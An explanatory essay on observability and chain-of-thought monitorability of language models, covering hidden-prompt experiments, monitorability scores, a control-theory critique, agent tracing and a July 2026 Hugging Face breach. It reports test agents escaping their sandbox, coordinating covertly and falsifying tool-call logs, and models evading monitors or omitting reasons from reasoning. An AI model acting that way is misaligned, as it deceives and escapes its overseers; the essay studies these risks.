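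A toy bot illustrates the effect. Its dictionary is the ten digits, and its provider has given it one hidden digit, s. At each step, the bot multiplies the latest visible digit by s and prints the last digit of the product. The product corresponds to the internal state y, and taking its last digit corresponds to π.

Suppose the user types 5. If the hidden digit is 1, the product is 5 at every step and the bot prints 5 forever. If the hidden digit is 3, the product is 15 at every step, and the bot also prints 5 forever. The visible text is the same even though the internal states differ. All five odd digits produce this text, so a user who sees only fives can narrow the hidden digit from ten possibilities to five, but no further by watching.

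If the user types 1, the bot's first reply is the hidden digit. If the user types 2, the hidden digits still fall into pairs that the user can't tell apart, such as 1 and 6. So whether the bot is observable depends on what the user types, which is why the paper defines observability for a given user prompt.

The example also shows why past behaviour is weak evidence of how a system with a hidden prompt will behave. The bots with hidden digits 1 and 3 could both print fives for a year and still print different outputs as soon as somebody typed a 2.

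If a model always picks its most probable token, a hidden prompt is not observable from a reply shorter than the prompt. With a dictionary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible hidden prompts of n tokens but only V^τ possible replies of τ tokens, so when n is larger than τ, at least two hidden prompts must give the same reply. When the reply is at least as long as the prompt, every hidden prompt could give a different reply, but this is not guaranteed.

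### The GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. They put one of 100 hidden tokens in front of an ordinary sentence and had the model write up to 100 tokens, always picking the most probable next token. Then they looked for the largest group of hidden tokens that all led to exactly the same text.

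They repeated the test with two other hidden elements. One was a vector made by averaging ten random tokens, which corresponds to no word. The other was a memory that carried part of each step's result over to the next. The provider chose one of 20 settings for this memory, and the user did not know which. The table gives the size of the largest indistinguishable group as a share of all the possibilities.

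| What the user cannot see | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary token | 35% | 20% |
| A vector averaging ten tokens | 70% | 15% |
| The setting of a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

GPT-2 wrote the same text when any of about 35 of the 100 hidden tokens was placed before the same sentence. In a fully observable system, each hidden token would lead to different text.

These percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The models are old and small, and one stray token influences a model much less than a page of instructions that a company wrote to change its behaviour. But a page of instructions also has vastly more possible variants, many of which would make no difference to a given conversation. Users of current chatbots still cannot assume that the visible text is enough to identify the hidden text.

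As in the toy case, a well-chosen question makes hidden states much easier to tell apart. With 1,000 possible hidden tokens in GPT-2, Liu and colleagues searched for the user prompt that best distinguished them, and the largest group of indistinguishable tokens shrank to 1%, or about ten. But the search needed access to the model's internals and could use vectors that match no token, so an ordinary user could not have typed the resulting prompt. Whether a better search could separate all 1,000 is an open problem.

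In these experiments, each hidden prompt produced its own internal trajectory, so the provider could choose among trajectories that the user could not tell apart. Liu and colleagues also showed that a provider can choose a hidden prompt that affects the text only later in the reply. They point out that this does not make the model controllable by the provider, because some internal states may not be reachable with any hidden prompt.

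### Recovering a state and understanding it

The theorem supports treating the complete text, including the hidden prompt, as a full record of what an ordinary language model carried forward, because the model has no other memory. An investigator who has that text and the model's weights (the fixed numbers set by training) can rerun the model and recover its internal states, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

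The investigator would then have a very large set of numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 for each token in each of its 12 layers, and current models use many more. The theorem does not help the investigator find out what the numbers represent or why they lead to one answer rather than another.

The theorem could not help, because it holds for any deterministic φ. Two models could have printed the same tokens in every conversation so far, even though one would stay helpful in all circumstances and the other would start to sabotage its user's work after reading some rare phrase. Both are observable in the paper's sense, and their windows have been identical at every step. The difference lies in their weights, which the theorem takes as given. "Observable" here means that the reader can recover the inputs to the computation, not the model's aims.

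Liu and colleagues draw one conclusion about safety from their result, that current models without hidden prompts "cannot be used as Trojan Horses". This is right for the Trojan horses the paper studies, which keep the harmful instructions in a hidden prompt and leave the weights unchanged. It would be wrong for a model whose weights contain the harmful behaviour, because the theorem is only about text. The paper mentions this possibility and attributes it to earlier work.

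Knowing the starting text is a strong condition because, according to the paper, an observer who knows the starting state of a deterministic system can trivially compute everything that follows. Even if a deterministic model fed vectors back to itself and did all its reasoning in vectors that no human can read, someone with its weights and full prompt could still recover every state.

Whether a model's hidden state can be read also depends on who is looking, so a claim that a model is observable is incomplete unless it names the observer. The provider has the system prompt, the full text and the weights. The user has only the conversation, and if the software also hides the model's working notes, the user cannot see part of the window even when there is no system prompt. An outside auditor has whatever access the provider grants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report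 for its flagship model released in September 2026, describes the access given to Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Apollo could read Astra's written reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so for some comparisons it had to use the older GPT-5.5.

### Monitorability of written reasoning

Most people who want to read a language model's text for safety reasons want to know whether the model is about to do something bad, rather than what its hidden state is. Reasoning models help with this because they write a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before they act or answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually a second language model, can predict a property of the first model's behaviour from what the monitor can read.

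In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations argued for relying on this text. Their argument starts from the same architectural fact as the observability theorem. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text.

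Korbak and colleagues then add a premise that does not follow from the theorem: people can by default understand what the model writes. They think this holds for current models because training on human writing strongly inclines these models to use words in the usual way. They admit that a model could in principle use the same tokens with completely different meanings. The observability theorem would apply equally to such a model, since its tokens would be just as visible.

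A model needs to think out loud only on hard tasks. On easier ones it may still write its reasoning down, but only from what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity, which further training could remove. They say that training that rewards a chain of thought for looking good could weaken monitorability, as could new designs that let models reason in vectors. They concede that even on hard tasks a model may write down reasoning that looks harmless and leave out the incriminating part, and that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning.

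Later work has confirmed the first of these concessions. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks into four levels by how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. They tested the three lowest levels on hard prediction tasks and found monitoring failures at each, including cases where the model needed the text to reach its answer.

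Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes.

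A dispute over Astra's design shows how much observability and monitorability can differ. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's reported use in Astra of looped Transformers, which pass material through the same layers several times. They were less worried about Astra than about a precedent that would lead other companies to build models whose reasoning steps nobody can read. If the looping happens between one token and the next, it is part of φ, and the theorem of Liu and colleagues still applies. A model could therefore do much more unwritten reasoning and remain observable in their sense.

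### How monitorability is scored

Researchers need cases in which they already know the truth to score monitorability. OpenAI's test suite has three kinds of tests. In an intervention test, the tester makes a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify steps the model took, such as which theorem it used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

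The usual score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as sensitivity (the share of bad cases the monitor catches) times specificity (the share of innocent cases it clears). Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs. If the monitor catches 15 of the 20 and clears 72 of the 80 honest runs, it scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 80 of the 100 runs but would score zero, because it would catch nothing. One that always raised an alarm would also score zero, and tossing a coin would score about 0.25.

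The score depends on both the model and the monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than Astra on one set of impossible coding tasks when both wrote at length, because some of Sol's honest reasoning mentioned temporary hacks and looked suspicious to the monitor. A better monitor might have raised Sol's score without changing Sol.

A monitor can also succeed without a full account of the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning the model used. Text that includes the incriminating part of the reasoning in readable form is enough to catch a dangerous action. Monitorability is therefore a more modest goal than understanding the model, and it is different from recovering the model's state.

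AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly than sources that apply the word only to written reasoning. It defines it as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. By that definition, a model that stopped writing down its reasoning could still be monitorable if people could tell what it was doing from its actions.

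### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It added that the findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was overall less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

The first caveat needs qualifying, because OpenAI's standard tests, in which nobody told the model to hide anything, also went down. The results depended on what the monitor could read:

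| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions together | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the fall in the top row comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and on several tests the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared texts of similar length. An empty chain of thought clearly shows the difference between the two properties. The user can see every token, so nothing about the state is missing, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning has no evidence to use.

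On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In one, about health questions, OpenAI's intervention shifted Astra's answers. Astra's written reasoning was fully visible, but it omitted this cause and gave what looked like independent grounds for the answers.

OpenAI's second caveat, about better behaviour, rests partly on a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, against 73 for Sol. A drop in flags is harder to interpret when the monitor has also become worse at reading the model, because it may have missed some cases. But OpenAI says that highly destructive actions should be visible to a monitor that reads only actions, and on that measure Astra did better than Sol. So the drop probably reflects some real improvement, though this is less certain for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately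 doing poor work, than for destructive actions, such as deleting files.

AISI found a similar trend across several companies' models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Both OpenAI and AISI found that when testers have models try to evade monitors, recent models succeed against some kinds of monitor more often than earlier models did.

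Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. They conclude that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

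One response is to make companies publish more. Korbak and colleagues had already recommended that developers report monitorability results with each model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful monitoring into a chain of five conditions and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest failed condition in the chain shows where the monitoring first failed.

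### A controllability score that should be low

One measure Pachocki and colleagues used is chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, a model's ability to control properties of its own written reasoning. OpenAI regards a low score as good news because a model that cannot shape its reasoning text on request probably can't shape it to mislead a monitor either.

The test gives a model an ordinary exam question and an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The full collection has more than 13,000 such tasks, and OpenAI reported results for the question-answering part. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared ones of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

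In one example, the models were told to alternate capital and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its text considering whether and how to comply, then reasoned in normal capitalization. Astra complied from the first word. Both models got the answer right.

OpenAI reports that the score rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and that this had not happened with earlier models. It has not established the cause, but it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning text to any significant extent.

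In the GenCtrl tests, the same result would count as a success because the newer model hits the requested target far more often. OpenAI calls it a warning because a monitor relies on this text, and the text's value as evidence depends on nobody having arranged it. Whether a high or low score is better depends on which text the model is controlling and who needs to trust that text.

It is still uncertain whether this score predicts monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and six monitorability tests, and found that the relationship depends on the kind of instruction and the test. A model that easily follows an instruction about capital letters might be no better at leaving out the reason for its answer.

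AISI's version of the test is closer to the real worry, because AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over texts of tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

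## A proposal to rebuild alignment on control theory

The studies described so far borrow a few ideas from control theory to answer particular questions about language models. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) goes further and proposes making formal control theory central to alignment research, the effort to get AI systems to act as people intend. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. Elija Perrier, a researcher at the University of Technology, Sydney, posted it in June 2025, when it was under review for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. There appears to be no revised version or published reply.

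The paper names two gaps in alignment research. The first, the "formalisation problem", is that many results are observations about specific models, which makes them hard to generalise or compare. For example, the guarantees from the tests by Cheng and colleagues hold only for the distribution of prompts they sampled. The second, the "alignment coordination problem", is that alignment work ranges from hardware to law, but researchers have no shared account of where each method acts or how the methods affect one another. This criticism still seems fair, since Nosrati and colleagues surveyed work that joins control theory and language models and found it fragmented and without a unified framework.

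### The ten-layer stack

Perrier's answer to the coordination problem is the Alignment Control Stack, which divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers. Each has its own measurements and its own methods of control, in a very broad sense of the word:

| Layer | Something people measure | Something people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Temperature, power use | Regulate voltage |
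| 2. System software | Memory use, blocked operations | Confine a program to a sandbox |
| 3. AI framework | Size of training updates | Cap updates that are too large |
| 4. Model architecture | Number of parameters | Remove unimportant weights |
| 5. Training process | Errors on held-out data | Filter the training data |
| 6. Behavioural output | Toxicity scores | Filter the replies |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Accuracy of explanations | Alter a model's internal numbers |
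| 8. Preference and reward | Human ratings | Train the model on those ratings |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Rates of cooperation | Set rules for how agents communicate |
| 10. Societal impact | Jobs lost or created | Pass laws |

The layers affect one another through what Perrier calls vertical interactions. For example, bad training data in layer 5 can undermine a good filter in layer 6, and an architecture that is easier to interpret may help people train the model on their preferences. Horizontal interactions occur between methods in the same layer, or between separate AI systems, which the paper treats as players in a game.

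Perrier also wants each layer to have a guarantee that designers of the next layer can rely on, such as a bound on its reachable set. The designer of an output filter could then work from known limits on the trained model's behavior. This would be very useful, but Perrier works out a guarantee only for a toy two-layer model.

### Several activities under one word

The table covers activities that have little in common besides the word "control". A sandbox is capability control, since it limits what a program can do. Voltage regulation is ordinary engineering feedback. Perrier also counts monitoring and audits as "detective controls", although in Kalman's terms they are observation.

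The paper lists the research programme called AI control among alignment methods, in the same category as red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. This grouping obscures the fact that most alignment methods try to give a model the right aims, whereas AI control measures have to work when that attempt has failed.

Layer 7 is devoted entirely to interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model do. Perrier notes that "control" in this layer often means using an understanding of the model to enable other controls. Most of the layer is therefore measurement, though researchers sometimes steer the model directly by altering its internal numbers.

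Formal control theory is meant to connect the layers. It applies easily to layer 1, where engineers know the state and the equations. In layer 10, nobody can write down the state of a society or the rule by which a law changes it. Perrier concedes that controls in this layer are mostly human and institutional, and says that formal methods have to work alongside economics and social-choice theory there.

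In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also take a broad view of control, but they argue that engineering definitions are too narrow for governments or schoolteachers. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition fits layer 10 much better than Kalman's does but, unlike Kalman's, it has no rank test.

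### A model of training with one score

The toy model joins layers 5 and 6. It has two equations:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w(t) is the list of the model's n weights at training step t, and u(t) is the update applied to them. The score y(t) is a single number, such as a toxicity rating, and c is a list of known numbers that gives how much each weight contributes to it. The noise in the first equation comes from the random choice of training examples, and the noise in the second from imperfect measurement. In Kalman's notation, A is the identity matrix, so the weights stay the same unless an update or noise changes them.

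Perrier wants to keep the score near a target without large weights or large updates. The function to minimise adds up, over the run, the squares of the score's distance from the target, the weights and the updates. Two standard tools apply to problems of this form.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) gives the best update when the operator knows the weights exactly. For a linear system with a squared cost, the best rule over a long run is to multiply the current deviation by a fixed number, called the gain. With one weight, and equal penalties for a deviation and an update of the same size, the gain is about 0.62, so each update removes about 62% of the remaining deviation.

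The Kalman filter is for an operator who sees only noisy readings. It keeps an estimate of the state and a variance, which measures how wrong the estimate is likely to be. At each step it predicts the next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. The adjustment is larger when the estimate is uncertain and smaller when the readings are noisy.

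Suppose there is one weight, c is 1, the training noise has a variance of 0.01 per step, and the measurement noise has a variance of 1. The variance of the estimate eventually settles at about 0.105 before each reading and 0.095 after it. The filter is then in a steady state, because each reading removes the 0.01 of variance that the training noise adds at each step. From then on, the filter moves the estimate 9.5% of the way towards each new reading.

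Under the separation principle, the Kalman filter and the regulator can be designed independently. If the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), the best possible controller feeds the filter's estimate into the regulator as though it were exact. An engineer doesn't need to make the regulator more cautious to allow for errors in the estimate.

Perrier combines the steady-state gains of the filter and the regulator and says the separation principle guarantees that the pair is "jointly optimal". The two layers would then interact with provably minimal expected cost, even though the operator sees only the score.

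### The condition the model fails

A steady-state filter needs a further condition, detectability. *Feedback Capacity of MIMO Gaussian Channels* (2021), a paper on communication theory, lists detectability among the necessary and sufficient conditions for the solution that a steady-state Kalman filter uses. Perrier says control theory can illuminate observability but does not test the toy model for observability or detectability, so the calculation below is not in Perrier's paper.

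The observability matrix has rows c, cA, cA² and so on. Since A is the identity, every row is c and the rank is always 1, so a model with two or more weights is not Kalman observable. It is not detectable either, because A leaves the unseen directions unchanged and they never decay. Watching for longer does not help because, unlike the hidden number in the earlier two-state example, the unseen directions never affect the score.

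(Steering is no problem. The update can move every weight separately, so the model is Kalman controllable.)

The steady-state equation shows the failure directly. Let P be the matrix of the filter's error variances before a reading, Σ the matrix of variances for the training noise, and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. With A equal to the identity, P cancels from both sides of Perrier's equation and leaves

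Σ = (Pc)(Pc)ᵀ / (cᵀPc + σ²),

where c is written as a column and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The left side is the uncertainty that the noise adds at each step, and the right side is what one reading removes. The right side is a column times a row, so its rank is at most 1. If the noise reaches every direction, Σ has rank n. With two or more weights, the two sides can't be equal and no steady-state filter exists.

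Suppose there are two weights and c = (1, 0), so the score depends only on the first. Independent noise with a variance of 0.01 is added to each weight at every step, and the measurement noise again has a variance of 1. The filter's error in estimating the first weight settles as before. The readings contain no information about the second weight, so its error variance grows by 0.01 per step, or by 10 over 1,000 steps. If the operator knows the second weight exactly at the start, the typical error after those 1,000 steps is about 3.2, the square root of 10.

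The gain does settle in this example, at about 0.095 for the first weight and zero for the second. An engineer could therefore run a filter with fixed gains, but its error in estimating the second weight would still grow without limit. If the noise affected only the first weight, the equation would have infinitely many solutions, because the uncertainty about the second weight would stay at its initial value, whatever that was.

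Adding more scores would help only a little. Each independent score reveals one more direction, so 1,000 scores for a model with 7 billion weights would still leave 6,999,999,000 directions unseen. Real training noise is probably very uneven across these directions, but for one score the equation requires all the noise to lie along a single direction.

The derivation also has two smaller errors, both easy to correct. The update rule contains no term for the target score, so it can be optimal only when the target is zero. The filter equation applies the update with the wrong sign, so the predicted weights move in the opposite direction from the update.

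### A version of the claim that holds

Perrier's cost covers a finite number of steps, and over a finite run a Kalman filter does exist. An engineer computes a new gain for each step, starting from the initial uncertainty, and does the same for the regulator, working backwards from the end. The separation principle applies to this pair, and the pair is optimal for that cost. (Fixed gains are generally not optimal over a finite run, even for a system that has a steady state.)

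"Optimal" here means only that no other use of the same readings would do better on average. In the example, the optimal controller still leaves an error variance of at least 10 in the second weight after 1,000 steps. If the cost penalises that weight, the expected cost per step grows as long as training continues.

The operator can also regulate the score itself, c·w(t). It is a single number that follows its own one-line rule, and the readings measure it with some noise. It has a steady-state filter, with the variances worked out above for one weight. The operator can hold the score near its target indefinitely while w drifts in the other directions.

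Drift in the other directions is harmless if they have no effect on anything people care about. But weights that do not affect a model's toxicity score may affect whether it writes secure code, and the toxicity readings would not show that change.

Minimising the cost also doesn't guarantee that the score stays below a limit. Perrier's example of a target is a toxicity score no higher than some threshold, but the squared cost penalises a score below the target as much as one above it. With the numbers above, even if updates carried no penalty and the operator used each reading to correct the whole estimated deviation, the true score would be more than 0.5 above the target at about 6% of steps. An operator who needs a hard limit has to set a lower target or use a different method.

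Some researchers already use control theory for this more limited kind of task. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes external controllers that regulate a network while it runs, without changing its weights. Some of these controllers use control barrier functions, which restrict the inputs to ones that keep the state inside a safe set.

### Perrier's replies to critics

Perrier anticipates several objections, starting with complexity. Large models have billions of parameters, behave nonlinearly and do things their designers did not expect, so critics doubt that control theory can describe them or that the calculations would be feasible. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control are designed for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still provide "valuable insights and safety bounds". Engineers also use methods such as model predictive control,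 which plans a short way ahead, acts and then plans again, without finding the perfect solution.

The reply is right about insights. The toy model is a very crude approximation of training, but checking it is useful because it shows that people can't learn about most of what training changes by watching one score, however long they watch.

Robust control can guarantee good behaviour for every system within a stated distance of the approximate model, so a safety bound also requires showing that the real system lies within that distance. Aircraft engineers can show this with wind tunnels and test flights. Perrier offers no such measurement for a language model, and lists "tractable but faithful" models of AI agents among the tasks for future research.

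Perrier answers critics who would rather study a model's internals by arguing that interpretability and control theory complement each other. The toy model supports this. A developer has every weight stored in a file and does not need to estimate them from a score. But the developer does not know c, the relation between the weights and the behaviour, which the toy model assumes is known. In a real network this relation is not a fixed list of numbers, and interpretability research might help to find it.

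Another objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier says that this affects any method based on optimisation, and that robust and game-theoretic methods can account for attempts to exploit the measure. Rival methods do have the same problem, but robust methods protect against disturbances that the designer has described in advance, and the loopholes that cause the most trouble tend to be ones nobody thought of. The toy model doesn't include an opponent, since both of its disturbances are random noise. The paper's appendix gives equations for an adversary who chooses the worst disturbance, but does not apply them to training.

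Many practitioners prefer to learn by experiment and gradual release. Perrier does not oppose this, but asks only that formal principles guide when and how people adapt their methods.

A similar dispute had taken place a few months earlier over *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), an essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. The essay argues that alignment theory has been too pessimistic because it assumes that developers must get an AI's values exactly right at the start, as if a spacecraft had to reach its destination without any corrections on the way. Such corrections depend on knowing where the spacecraft is and what its engines do, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, calling control theory "a framework at best".

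The comment also describes what Perrier's paper can support. The separation principle is a proven theorem, but it applies only to systems that meet certain conditions. For a system that nobody has checked, it provides a useful list of things to check, but not the assurance Perrier hopes to give governments and regulators. The toy model fails one of the conditions, but this does not refute the broader proposal, because researchers could choose a better model.

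*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk over time, uses the same kind of filter and applies the theorem properly. It states detectability and a corresponding condition on the noise as assumptions before claiming that its long-run uncertainty settles. Detectability may still not hold for real AI risks, but stating the assumption lets a regulator see what evidence to ask for.

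## Observability software for AI agents and the Hugging Face attack

Many companies run AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. These companies use observability software to record what the agents do. The software industry calls this practice "observability", but it has no test like the one in control theory, where an engineer can calculate from a system's equations whether the system is observable.

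### How software engineers took the word from Kalman

Charity Majors, who co-founded the observability company Honeycomb, did much to spread the software sense of "observability." In *Observability is a Many-Splendored Definition*, she writes that the term is borrowed from control theory and that, applied to software, it means being able to ask any question about a system without having to predict the question.

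One of Majors's examples is a rise in errors that affects only people with one version of a phone's software and one language pack, in three countries, when they click a particular button. Nobody would have set up a chart for that combination, so an engineer can find it only if the software recorded all these facts together for every request. Majors therefore wants each service to emit one large record per request, containing all the information it has about that request.

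Majors argues that "metrics, logs and traces", which many vendors use as the definition of observability, are only types of data. Vendors often call the three types "pillars", but she writes in *How many pillars of observability can you fit on the head of a pin?* that "there are no pillars". A metric, such as an error rate, usually combines many requests before it is stored, so engineers can't recover a single request from it. Logs are lines of text and work best when the engineer already knows what to search for. Traces show events in time order, and she considers them a big part of observability but not the whole of it.

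In the O'Reilly book chapter *What Is Observability?*, Majors and her co-authors accuse these vendors of using "observability" as a synonym for telemetry because they sell telemetry tools. Majors and her co-authors admit that they are vendors too.

The software definition changes what the engineer has to do. Kalman's theory takes the measurements as given, but software engineers write the code that emits the readings and can add more. Majors advises them to record so much that they will probably be able to answer later questions, though they cannot calculate when they have recorded enough.

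Bryan Cantrill, then chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, argued in 2018 that Kalman's property does not suit software. Shkuro explains in *Mastering Distributed Tracing* that Cantrill considered software too complex for anyone to know its complete internal state, so no software would meet Kalman's yes-or-no definition of observability. Shkuro prefers a definition that allows degrees, in which a system is more observable the more questions people can ask and answer about it.

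This objection is convincing for an agent at work. Liu and colleagues proved that a language model on its own is observable, in a sense close to Kalman's, if the observer has all its text. But an agent also changes files and contacts other computers. Those files and computers are part of the state of the whole system, and nobody records all of them.

*Observations on Observability* (2019) makes the opposite complaint, that software engineers gave up a useful technical meaning. It suggests that people borrowed Kalman's word to make their work sound more legitimate. "Visibility" would be a more accurate name for what the tools provide. The essay predicts that engineers will one day run large software systems like chemical plants, with controllers that respond to continuous signals, and will then want the original meaning back.

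The essay concedes that the complaint can sound pedantic, but the software sense does leave something out. In control theory, an engineer usually recovers the state to choose the next input, while observability tools for software have no input to choose. In a passage that Willison (2021) posted, a performance consultant recalls that because observability tools "looked but didn't touch", starting with them helped gain clients' trust.

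### One agent run as a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, so one tool can read the records of many programs. It represents an agent run as a trace made up of spans, each describing one operation and its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes an "invoke_agent" span that covers the whole run and contains a "chat" span for each call to the language model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool use.

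Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent whether an order has shipped, and the agent takes 45 seconds to answer. With invented numbers, the trace might look like this:

| Span | Starts at | Lasts | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | 0 s | 45 s | Agent's name and version |
| chat | 0 s | 3 s | 900 tokens in, 40 out; stopped to use a tool |
| execute_tool (order lookup) | 3 s | 30 s | Error: timeout |
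| chat | 33 s | 3 s | 1,000 tokens in, 40 out; stopped to use a tool |
| execute_tool (order lookup) | 36 s | 5 s | No error |
| chat | 41 s | 4 s | 1,300 tokens in, 60 out; finished |

An engineer can see immediately that the order lookup caused the delay, not the model. The lookup failed after 30 seconds and the agent tried again. The run used 3,200 input tokens at $2 per million and 140 output tokens at $10 per million, so it cost about 0.8 cents.

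OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives each field a requirement level. Every span must name the operation and the model's provider. Some other fields, such as the agent's name and the type of any error, are required when they apply or when the information is available. Token counts and the reason the model stopped are only recommended.

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the standing instructions to the model, the chat history, what the agent sends to its tools and what the tools return, because this content can contain sensitive data. All of it is "opt-in", so software records it only if somebody chooses to.

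These conventions are not final. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry still labeled the agent document "Development", and in May it said the conventions were already in use and under active development. It has marked only a few general fields as stable, such as the error type and the server's address.

The table shows which questions an engineer could answer about the shop's agent.

| Question | With default settings | With content recorded |
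|---|---|---|
| Which tool did the agent use, when, and for how long? | Yes | Yes |
| How many tokens did the run use? | Yes | Yes |
| Which order did the agent look up, and what came back? | No | Yes |
| Why did the agent act as it did? | No | Only what the model wrote about it |
| What happened outside the recorded calls? | No | No |

The default settings leave out the text, which the observability theorem for language models requires. An engineer who has only model names, times and token counts cannot work out the model's state, even with a copy of its weights.

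Recording the content solves that problem, but the model's text may not include the reason for its action, so researchers study monitorability separately. Traces also miss some events. If an agent uses a tool to start a program that later contacts another computer, the trace shows the tool call but not the contact, unless somebody wrote code to record it. Many companies also keep only a sample of their records, or delete them after a short time, to save money.

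### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Some of the agents it was testing got out of their closed environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

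OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

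Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, told Hugging Face, and announced this publicly the next day.

When a company says "we have observability", it may mean that it records what its agents do, notices when they misbehave, understands what happened, or can stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI had most of the records but was slow to notice, understand and stop the attack.

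### Recording

OpenAI's records were much fuller than a default OpenTelemetry trace. OpenAI gave the investigators, two from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' actions and complete chains of thought. It also gave them the contents of the main message board, which they sorted into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with a few thousand items left over.

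To find out how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. It estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. Many transcripts have small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' environments wiped recent activity. The transcripts also did not include times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

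METR found that an agent had falsified the record of a tool call in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one case, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind and says it may have missed better-hidden ones.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's account, and neither report explains the difference. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

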